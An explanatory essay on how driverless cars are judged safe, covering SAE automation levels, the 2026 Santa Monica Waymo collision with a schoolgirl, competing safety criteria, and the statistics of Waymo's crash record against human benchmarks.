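# What driverless cars teach about safety and risk: validation, trust and the handover of control

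## What is a driverless car, and who is driving at each level of automation?

A driverless car is a road vehicle in which a computer system does the driving for all or part of a trip. Engineers have built experimental ones since the 1980s, and since 2020 the public has been able to hail taxis with nobody at the wheel. These cars share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who never agreed to be in a trial. Governments license the cars, accident investigators examine their crashes, and engineers correct their faults while the cars remain in service. This has produced an unusually long public record of people trying to make an AI system safe, arguing over whether they have succeeded, and finding out where they were wrong.

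People use "self-driving" both for cars that need a watchful driver and for cars that have no steering wheel. The usual reference for terms is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, which lists "self-driving" and "autonomous" as deprecated. It defines an automated driving system, or ADS, as hardware and software that can do the whole driving task for a sustained period. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It does not include choosing the destination, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS because it acts only for a moment, after which the driver continues driving.

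### One drive, step by step

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger and was passing a queue of stopped cars in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and hurried across the street in front of it. The Waymo car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal accident investigator. The account does not give a probable cause or describe what the software computed, but the scene helps show what any automated driving system (ADS) has to do.

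The system starts by measuring its surroundings. Cameras record colour and shape, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. Many systems also match these readings against a detailed map to work out the car's position. None of this equipment gives a dependable view through a large SUV, and there was one just ahead of the girl's car.

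Next, the recognition stage groups pixels and points into objects and gives each a position, a speed and a label such as parked car, kerb or child. The software then predicts where every moving object could be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability attached to each. A child who appears between two cars, for example, may stop at the edge of the lane or keep running. The planning stage compares paths and speeds the car could take, scores them for collision risk, compliance with traffic law and comfort, and selects one. Finally, the control stage turns the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure. The loop repeats many times a second, which is necessary because a car at 17 mph travels about 25 feet each second.

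Engineers now train most of the recognition stage rather than writing it by hand. They show a neural network many labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. They commonly train prediction similarly, on recordings of how people and vehicles have moved. Planning has tended to mix learned parts with written rules, while steering and brake control relies largely on conventional engineering. The learned share is growing. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that the industry is moving from explicitly programmed driver assistance to "end-to-end" models, which are trained to generate the driving actions directly.

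Engineers cannot write down and check what a driverless car should do in every scene, because there are too many scenes. Even 40 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining, whether a school is near or whether a car door is open, allow 2⁴⁰ different scenes, about 1.1 trillion, and 40 facts cannot fully describe a real street. Training avoids this problem by having a neural network generalise from examples. But the network's behaviour depends on all its weights together, so an engineer can read every weight and still not find one that stands for "child". Testing shows what the network does only in the scenes somebody thought to test, and the scenes that matter most for safety are often rare, with few examples to train or test on.

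A licensing authority cannot inspect a human driver's brain either, and a driving test covers very few situations. But the authority has decades of crash statistics on human drivers, and it can assume that a new driver knows what a child is and what a child might do. It cannot assume this of new software. Engineers can, however, put simple written checks around the learned parts, such as a rule to brake for any solid object in the path, whatever its label. People can inspect a rule like that, though it still depends on the sensors detecting the object and does not distinguish between a concrete block and an empty bag.

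### Who must act when the system fails?

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself everywhere a person could). Nearly all the arguments about safety concern Levels 2, 3 and 4, which are easiest to tell apart by who has to act when something goes wrong.

At Level 2 the driver must take over immediately when needed, without waiting for a warning. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* describes one such system, Highway Assistant, which controls steering, speed and distance at up to 130 km/h. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road throughout, and a camera checks that they are attentive. Ford's BlueCruise, which drivers had switched on before two fatal crashes in 2024, is also a hands-free Level 2 system. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language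 explanation of the standard, gives the useful rule of thumb that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

Each level of automation describes the role a person is supposed to perform, which people do not always do. SAE International states that a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. Classifying a car as Level 2 therefore means that the driver is supposed to catch its errors, but it is no evidence that the driver will.

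At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task and the person may look away, but must take over when the system issues a takeover request. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a €6,000 option sold only in Germany, let the driver answer e-mails or watch a film in slow motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The standard compares the person's duty to hearing a fire alarm, which people don't have to watch but must respond to when it rings. After the request, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds. If the driver did nothing, the BMW braked to a controlled standstill. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves when there is a free hard shoulder, but Level 3 still needs a person because the system does not have to be able to reach a safe stop in every case.

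Moving this responsibility from driver to car is expensive. The Czech motoring site Auto.cz, in *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*, notes that Mercedes's Drive Pilot had back-up steering, brakes and power supply, so that one broken part would not leave the car out of control while its driver was reading. Buyers were not keen to pay for it. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW and Mercedes, the only two companies selling Level 3 cars in Germany, both left Level 3 out of their revised flagship models, citing weak demand. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* says Mercedes will skip Level 3 and move to Level 4 after 2030, but Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* cites company statements that a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h is still in development. The second account seems better supported, since it draws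 on several statements made over the year.

At Level 4 the system itself must cope with the failure. Waymo classes its robotaxis as Level 4, and a passenger in one has no duty to act, though people elsewhere may still help. After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency number and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb. SAE International calls this remote assistance, because the person supplies information or advice while the car controls its own steering and braking. If the person took over those controls in real time, that would be remote driving, and the standard would count that person as the driver.

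The levels do not rank quality. BMW's Level 2 system, for example, worked at more than twice the speed of its Level 3 system, and on many more roads. The standard is descriptive and sets no safety requirements. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on at the time, not to the car as a whole, and one car can have features at several levels.

A Level 3 or Level 4 system is designed to work only on certain roads and within certain limits of speed, weather and other conditions, which together are called its operational design domain. Personal Pilot L3 had a narrow domain. It was restricted to German motorways and to a maximum speed, and BMWBlog reports that it also did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or at temperatures below 3°C. A Level 5 system would have no such limits, but no company offers one.

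The boundary is less clear in practice. SAE International gives the example of an ADS that needs clear lane markings and reaches a stretch where they have faded. It may continue briefly by following the car ahead or relying on its map, and issue a takeover request only if the markings stay unclear. The ADS itself makes that decision, so a safe exit depends on it detecting that it has reached its limits, which is hard if it has misread the scene.

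When a trip cannot safely continue, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 4 car may pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, or just stop in its lane if the fault is severe enough. The risk is minimal relative to the circumstances, so a car stopped in a live motorway lane meets the definition even though it and the vehicles behind it may still be in some danger.

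### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers use these words more narrowly than most people do. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a car moving past stopped vehicles that hide people from view. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. In the simplest version one lists the possible harmful events, multiplies the probability *p* of each by its severity *s*, and adds up the results:

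R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Better sensors lower the chance of hitting a child, and driving slowly lowers both the chance and the severity of a collision. An impact at 17 mph carries a little under half the energy of one at 25 mph, the speed limit where the Santa Monica collision took place, and braking reduces the energy further. Residual risk is what remains after all such measures. It is never zero for a moving car, because a child can always step out within its stopping distance.

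The formula is less exact than it looks because it needs a probability for each event, and the events an ADS is most likely to be unprepared for are the ones nobody listed. Its result also has to be multiplied by exposure. Even a mishap that occurs once in a million trips should happen about every two weeks in a fleet making half a million trips a week.

### Deployment in late 2026

Waymo operates in 15 US metropolitan areas and says it provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*), up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). State data, which are firmer, show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo plans to expand to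 London and Tokyo next (Infobae, 2026, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*), but it stopped carrying riders on freeways in November after California banned its driverless cars from them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Tesla's Robotaxi service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, as well as the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers still supervise the cars. Its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying riders in Austin in September and has since reached Dallas (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). On 17 November, Texas's register for driverless operation listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles, though a registered car may not be carrying anyone (Teslarati, 2026, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*). Tesla owners still get only software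 that they must supervise (Engadget, 2026, *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year*). Aurora began driverless truck runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, and by that year Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide all had driverless taxis in Chinese cities.

In March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. A safety driver was in the car to intervene when the system made a mistake. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, investigators then examined the limits of the system, the oversight of the safety driver, the company's safety culture, and state and federal policy on testing. The cars have improved a great deal since then, but developers still have to prove that a car is safe enough, ensure that control passes between machine and person without a gap, and earn the trust of people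 who cannot check their claims.

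## How safe is safe enough?

Every moving car carries some residual risk, so a regulator who wants to allow driverless cars has to decide how much harm to accept. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) warns that when lawmakers write rules as though safety meant zero risk, developers cannot be sure what the law requires of them, and in the worst case the cars never reach the road. Regulators, engineers and ethicists have proposed several more workable criteria, but these sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same car is safe enough.

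### Five criteria

The simplest criterion is that the car should crash less often per mile than the average human driver. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe this as the industry's usual argument, normally made as a promise to cut national road deaths. They object that the average hides large differences in risk. In Pennsylvania, for example, people die about five times as often per mile on the most dangerous class of road as on the safest. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers cause 15 deaths per billion miles across all of a state's roads but only 5 on its best motorway. An automated car that keeps to that motorway and causes 10 deaths per billion miles has a death rate a third lower than the average driver's, but twice that of human drivers on the same road.

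Positive risk balance deals with this by comparing the automated car with the human driving it replaces, so the motorway car fails. The idea comes from a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that authorities could not justify licensing automated systems unless the systems were expected to cause less harm than human driving. The commission would accept the unavoidable remaining risk of a system that met this condition. German carmakers in particular have adopted the criterion.

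The answer still depends on what the comparison holds constant, including the cars' equipment. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends counting injuries as well as deaths, and matching the benchmark to the car's operational design domain. A stricter version would compare the car only with unimpaired drivers. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because of automatic emergency braking that older cars lack. A person driving the same new car would do better than the computer. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, and they cite an analysis by Goodall (2023) in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off.

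The prevailing criterion in the United States and the European Union is the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". In practice, engineers list the hazards, rate each one and reduce it until none is unreasonable. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard does not explicitly require anyone to add up the remaining risks. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), works in a similar way when it seeks a recall over a particular defect. Tesla had to recall software that let its cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and a good overall crash rate would not have excused the defect.

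The reverse can also happen. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Crashes go up, but there may be no specific defect to recall, so the cars could pass as free of unreasonable risk while failing on positive risk balance.

In Britain the main criterion for safety engineers is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next reduction is grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent. For example, the maker of a car that already crashes a fifth as often as human drivers do might be able to prevent five deaths over the lifetimes of 10,000 cars by fitting each with a £200 sensor. The total cost would be £2 million, or £400,000 per death prevented. That is not grossly disproportionate, so the maker should fit the sensor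 even though the car is already safer than a human driver. Used alone, this criterion could allow a dangerous car on the road if its maker had run out of affordable improvements, so British safety regulators also set an upper limit on tolerable risk.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety in Great Britain than there would be without the cars. If automated taxis drove as well as careful people but were so cheap that traffic doubled, they could meet the first aim but fail the second, because total casualties could rise.

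The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or careless. A car that never drinks or texts might have half the average driver's crash rate and still follow too closely in fog, when a careful driver would drop back. A draft United Nations regulation uses nearly the same standard. The British provision is not yet in force, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects ministers to put the principles before Parliament next year.

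### The cost of waiting

A strict threshold may delay cars that would have saved lives. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves modelled US road deaths under a policy that lets consumers have automated cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average driver, and under policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save lives in the long run under any of the conditions they explored. At best it led to a similar number of deaths, and at worst to over half a million more.

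*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a summary from Kalra and Groves's research institute, RAND, describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of US miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

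Much of the difference between the two scenarios must come from the 20-year head start in replacing human-driven cars, because drivers take decades to switch. In the model, cars also learn faster when more of them are on the road, but here that brings near-perfection forward by only about five years.

The weakest assumption is that a regulator could recognise a car that is 10% safer. Koopman and Widen argue that nobody can measure such a small reduction in deaths early in deployment, and Kalra said there was no accepted method. If the regulator is wrong, early deployment might cause years of extra deaths before the promised gains arrive. Kalra also thought a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband had co-founded an automated vehicle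 company, and states that he had no influence on the work.

Driverless cars reached the public as taxis on selected streets rather than as cars for sale, so neither scenario came about. Developers can learn from real traffic this way while exposing fewer people to risk than a national launch would, which makes the choice less stark than in the two scenarios.

The moral disagreement remains. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* describes two medical analogies. A neurosurgeon argued that driverless cars have reached the point at which researchers would stop a medical trial early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. An author of a book on automated driving replied that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. The second analogy is weaker than it sounds, because a trial's monitors compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in the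 control group rather than stopping the trial merely because some patients die. But pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, have not agreed to take part.

### When the average improves and someone loses

Koopman and Widen accept positive risk balance as a minimum. Their first objection to using it alone is that total harm can fall while risk moves onto people who gain nothing from the cars. Here is an invented city of 500,000 people, with its traffic injuries in one year:

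| People injured | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car occupants | 800 | 400 | −50% |
| Pedestrians | 200 | 260 | +30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 660 | −34% |

On a simple count of injuries, the automated cars do much better. Pedestrians tend to suffer worse injuries than people inside cars, but weighting for severity would reverse the result only if a pedestrian's injury counted more than about 6.7 times (400 ÷ 60) as much as an occupant's.

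The totals don't show whether the riders and the pedestrians are the same people. If everyone in the city rides and walks in equal measure, each person's yearly chance of injury falls from 2 in 1,000 to about 1.3 in 1,000, and they all have reason to welcome the change. A resident who walks everywhere gets the 30% increase in risk and none of the reduction for riders. Children and people too poor to use the taxis are probably closer to the second case. Koopman gives a more extreme example with US figures. If pedestrian deaths tripled from 7,522 a year and nobody else died on the roads, total road deaths would still fall by more than two-fifths.

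A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls. The UK's Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2024) notes that the government also planned a fairness principle to protect vulnerable road users.

One objection to such a veto is that it also harms people. In the invented city, rejecting the cars would spare 60 pedestrians but injure 400 more people in cars. Nobody can name those 400 in advance, but their injuries would be just as real. The veto could also be triggered by chance. If a regulator checks 20 separate groups, each with a 5% chance of showing a false increase, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A workable rule therefore has to be limited to substantial increases in groups chosen beforehand. Koopman's own version rules out only "substantive" increases,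 and he does not demand perfection.

The best-known data so far also don't show the feared shift of injuries to pedestrians. Waymo claims its cars have 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, though another company's cars could do worse. I would also give a regulator more options than accepting or rejecting the fleet in the table. If slowing down near crossings would prevent most of the extra pedestrian injuries, the developer should do that first.

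Koopman and Widen's second objection is that a good safety record does not excuse negligence, the failure to take the care an ordinarily prudent person would. A driver with a clean 40-year record is still guilty if he runs a red light while drunk. A person who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to judge a computer driver's conduct as it would a person's, and to hold the manufacturer responsible.

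Those who judge driverless cars by their average safety can reply that courts and licensing authorities have different jobs. A hospital that halves its death rate still owes damages to a patient whom its staff negligently injure, but nobody closes the hospital for it. This argument works well for an isolated lapse but less well when thousands of cars run the same software, because a fault that sends one car through a red light may send others through too. Once the developer knows that such a fault recurs and can correct it at reasonable cost, a good average safety record does little to justify leaving it in place.

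### What the public asks for

Surveys suggest that many people want far more than a 10% improvement. Koopman and Widen cite work by Liu and colleagues (2018), who found that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Roughly 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so the tolerable toll would be 8,000 to 10,000 deaths and the broadly acceptable one about 400. The hundredfold standard is ten times stricter than the RAND model's "nearly perfect" threshold of 90% safer, at which cars would still cause a tenth of the deaths.

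These survey answers should not be read as a policy. Respondents who ask for a strict standard do not have to wait longer as a result, and hundreds of thousands of people now take driverless taxis every week without waiting for a hundredfold improvement. But passengers choose to ride, so their behaviour shows little about what pedestrians will accept.

British evidence is milder. When the government consulted on the "careful and competent" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious standard and others because they doubted the cars could meet it. People who answer consultations are rarely typical of the public, but the Department for Transport later commissioned six workshops in three places, where members of the public gave the standard moderate support. They liked it more once they understood that it was higher than average, though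 many found the phrase ambiguous. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash statistics, and one suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

The department also reports a survey by DG Cities, an urban innovation company, which found that a standard higher than "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support. CIHT (2026), the professional body for highways and transport, argues that the cars should do more than match careful drivers. The government has so far proposed that they match careful and competent drivers, arguing that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard and that requirements beyond the international ones would delay the cars and their benefits. The lack of a definition seems to me the stronger reason, although "careful and competent" is not easy to measure either.

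Engineers have a related disagreement, between safety-in-numbers and safety-by-design. Supporters of safety-in-numbers argue that the toll of human driving is already known, so enough miles with fewer injuries show that the car is safe. They compare the car to a vaccine, which doctors use because of its results even if they cannot explain every effect. Supporters of safety-by-design point out that the car is a heavy robot in a street nobody controls, so they want to know why it behaves as it does and what happens when a part fails. They regard a hundred million miles in the Nevada desert as poor evidence that the car is safe in London. A regulator needs both kinds of evidence, because a well-designed car can still perform badly, and a good safety record may not hold in a new city or after a software update.

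### The Santa Monica collision

A Waymo car's collision with a girl near her school shows how much a judgment of safety depends on the choice of human benchmark. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the collision happened at about 8:30 a.m. in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction made the impact much less severe.

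But the model measures the response only once the danger is visible. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that a careful person would already have been driving differently because of the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles that NHTSA described when it opened its investigation. He makes a similar point in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), noting that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

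Waymo's own figures allow a rough estimate of what earlier slowing would have achieved. A car that brakes at a steady rate *a* over a distance *d* slows from speed *u* to speed *v* according to

u² − v² = 2ad

With speeds in miles per hour, the Waymo car's braking gives 17² − 6² = 253. A car braking equally hard from the same spot would therefore have stopped in time from any speed up to √253, or about 15.9 mph, just above the 15 mph limit in force 40 feet earlier. Waymo's hypothetical human brakes later, which gives 17² − 14² = 93 and a top speed of √93, or about 9.6 mph. So a person with ordinary reactions who had slowed to a little under 10 mph would probably not have hit the girl. These estimates rest on rounded speeds and assume equally hard braking, but they are somewhat cautious because a slower car covers less ground before its brakes act.

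One could object that this judgment relies on hindsight. A driver who slowed to 10 mph beside every parked car would hold up city traffic, and Waymo's car was already well under the limit. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, police said the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. Nobody has published a measurement of how fast careful drivers pass that queue on a school morning.

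Still, a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is one of the clearest signs that a child may run out. Passing about 125 feet of stopped cars takes about 5 seconds at 17 mph and 8.5 seconds at 10 mph. The slower speed adds only three and a half seconds, so slowing down looks reasonably practicable.

The average-driver criterion and positive risk balance are of little use here, because one minor injury barely changes a crash rate. For absence of unreasonable risk, the issue is whether the car's normal behaviour near schools is a defect, and NHTSA is investigating whether it "exercised appropriate caution". The "careful and competent" standard covers both reaction and anticipation, and the draft British principles name hazard anticipation explicitly. Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver is useful evidence about reaction. On anticipation, I think Koopman has the better argument,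 though neither federal agency has reached a finding. NHTSA's finding will matter beyond this crash, because an estimated 3,067 vehicles had the same generation of Waymo's driving system.

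## How many miles prove a car safe, and what do the miles driven so far show?

Several of the criteria for "safe enough" depend on measuring a crash rate. Deaths are the hardest harm to measure because they are so rare per mile, even with people driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles before their record could show anything about deaths. Waymo has now driven far enough to reach the bottom of that range.

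### Driving without a death

Let F be the death rate per mile. Because deaths are so rare, F is nearly the same as the chance of a death in any one mile, so the chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Fn) when F is very small.

Now suppose a regulator wants to be confident, to a level C, that the car's true death rate is below F. The car has to drive so far without a death that a car with a rate of F would have had only a 1 − C chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for *n* gives

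n = −ln(1 − C) / F

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the year Kalra and Paddock used. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That figure is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

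More recent figures lower the requirement slightly. Roughly 40,000 deaths a year over about 3.2 trillion miles is 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, which reduces *n* to about 240 million miles. Fewer miles are needed because a higher death rate among human drivers is an easier standard for a driverless car to meet.

The choice of confidence level matters more. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, which would cut the distance needed from 275 million miles to 64 million. Even at 95% confidence, a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a one in 20 chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If one person dies along the way, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

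The formula also assumes that the car stays the same throughout. A developer that keeps changing its software has to argue that miles driven on earlier versions are still evidence of the current version's safety.

### Why stronger claims take billions of miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the car is probably no deadlier than human drivers. Estimating its death rate takes much more driving. If a fleet has *x* deaths, chance typically moves that count up or down by about √x, so the relative error shrinks only as 1/√x. To estimate the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, 1.96/√x must equal 0.2, so *x* is about 96. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to cover 8.8 billion miles to produce 96 deaths.

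Showing a modest improvement also takes many miles. In a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths and cars that are 20% safer would cause about 9, but chance moves either number by about three. Kalra and Paddock calculated that after 5 billion miles, cars that are 20% safer would have a 50% chance of passing a statistical test showing that they are safer than human drivers. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles.

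The number of miles needed depends mostly on the gap between the car's death rate and that of human drivers, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the miles. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to show, but by the same formula a car that halves deaths would need only about 1.1 billion. This supports Koopman and Widen's doubt that a regulator could recognise a car only 10% safer than human drivers.

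Kalra and Paddock, who had test fleets of about 100 cars in mind, concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* that Waymo now covers more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it could drive 275 million miles in about 16 months, though 11 billion would still take over 50 years. But Waymo collects most of those miles by running a public taxi service. The evidence arrives years after regulators had to decide whether to allow the service, so Kalra and Paddock were right on this point.

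Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles in the same 2013 data. Showing a 20% lower injury rate would take about 161 million miles, and Waymo has driven more than that.

### Estimating what human drivers would have done

Waymo has to estimate how often human drivers would crash on the routes its cars drive, because no one measures this directly. According to its public safety hub, the company counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies operating automated cars. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and estimated mileage from state records, including only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates.

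The benchmark then divides the number of vehicles in crashes, rather than the number of crashes, by the miles driven. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet counts one crashed vehicle each time one of its cars is hit. Comparing the fleet's rate with 1.9 would make it look almost twice as bad as it is.

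Waymo makes two more adjustments, and both can change the result considerably. The first is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo divides the reported injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes with a serious injury or an airbag deployment, although some of those probably go unreported too.

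The second adjustment is for location. Crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and taxis spend much of their time in crowded districts. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

### Waymo's record

Kusano and colleagues (2025), writing for Waymo in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, applied this method to 56.7 million rider-only miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and the reduction in single-vehicle injury crashes was also statistically significant.

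The newest release of the hub covers 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026, nearly five times that distance. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles six months earlier. The table shows the main types of injury crash in the new release, regardless of who was at fault. "Expected" is the benchmark's estimate of how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
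|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
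| All injury crashes | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are calculated as if the expected number were exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's own count. For example, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or 55 fewer, which works out at 3 crashes against 58 expected. With so few crashes, the same cars on the same streets might easily have had one or six.

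If such crashes happen independently and average *m* over this distance, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them:

P(k) = e^(−m) mᵏ / k!

The top of the 95% interval is the average at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving

e^(−m) (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025

gives an *m* of about 8.8. The bottom of the interval is the average at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.6. Dividing both by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the expected number, so the reduction is somewhere between 85% and 99%.

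Waymo's record can be compared fairly with the human benchmark, even though the benchmark draws on billions of miles and Waymo has driven far fewer. Almost all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the smaller crash count, which is Waymo's, so adding more human miles would barely narrow the interval.

The serious-injury count calls for caution because it may be missing recent crashes. The release from six months earlier also implies three such crashes, against 38 expected. So Waymo's cars drove another 100 million miles without adding one, while human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. The cars may simply have done very well. But Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication, which is most likely for recent crashes. Even if late reports raised the count to eight, the reduction would still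 be 86%.

### An outside count

The most useful check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Waymo quotes the institute's chief research officer on the hub under the heading of research partners, so IIHS isn't a hostile reviewer. But its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), handles unreported human crashes differently from Waymo. Waymo adds an estimate of those crashes to the human figures, while the study removes Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported.

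The researchers started with 1,692 reports that several companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and the end of 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They discarded those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, such as when a car scraped its underside entering a parking lot. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on the door. They answered yes or maybe for only 159.

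Waymo's cars were driving with nobody at the wheel in 64 of those crashes, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers on surface streets in the same urban areas. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figure, even though the two methods correct for unreported crashes in opposite ways.

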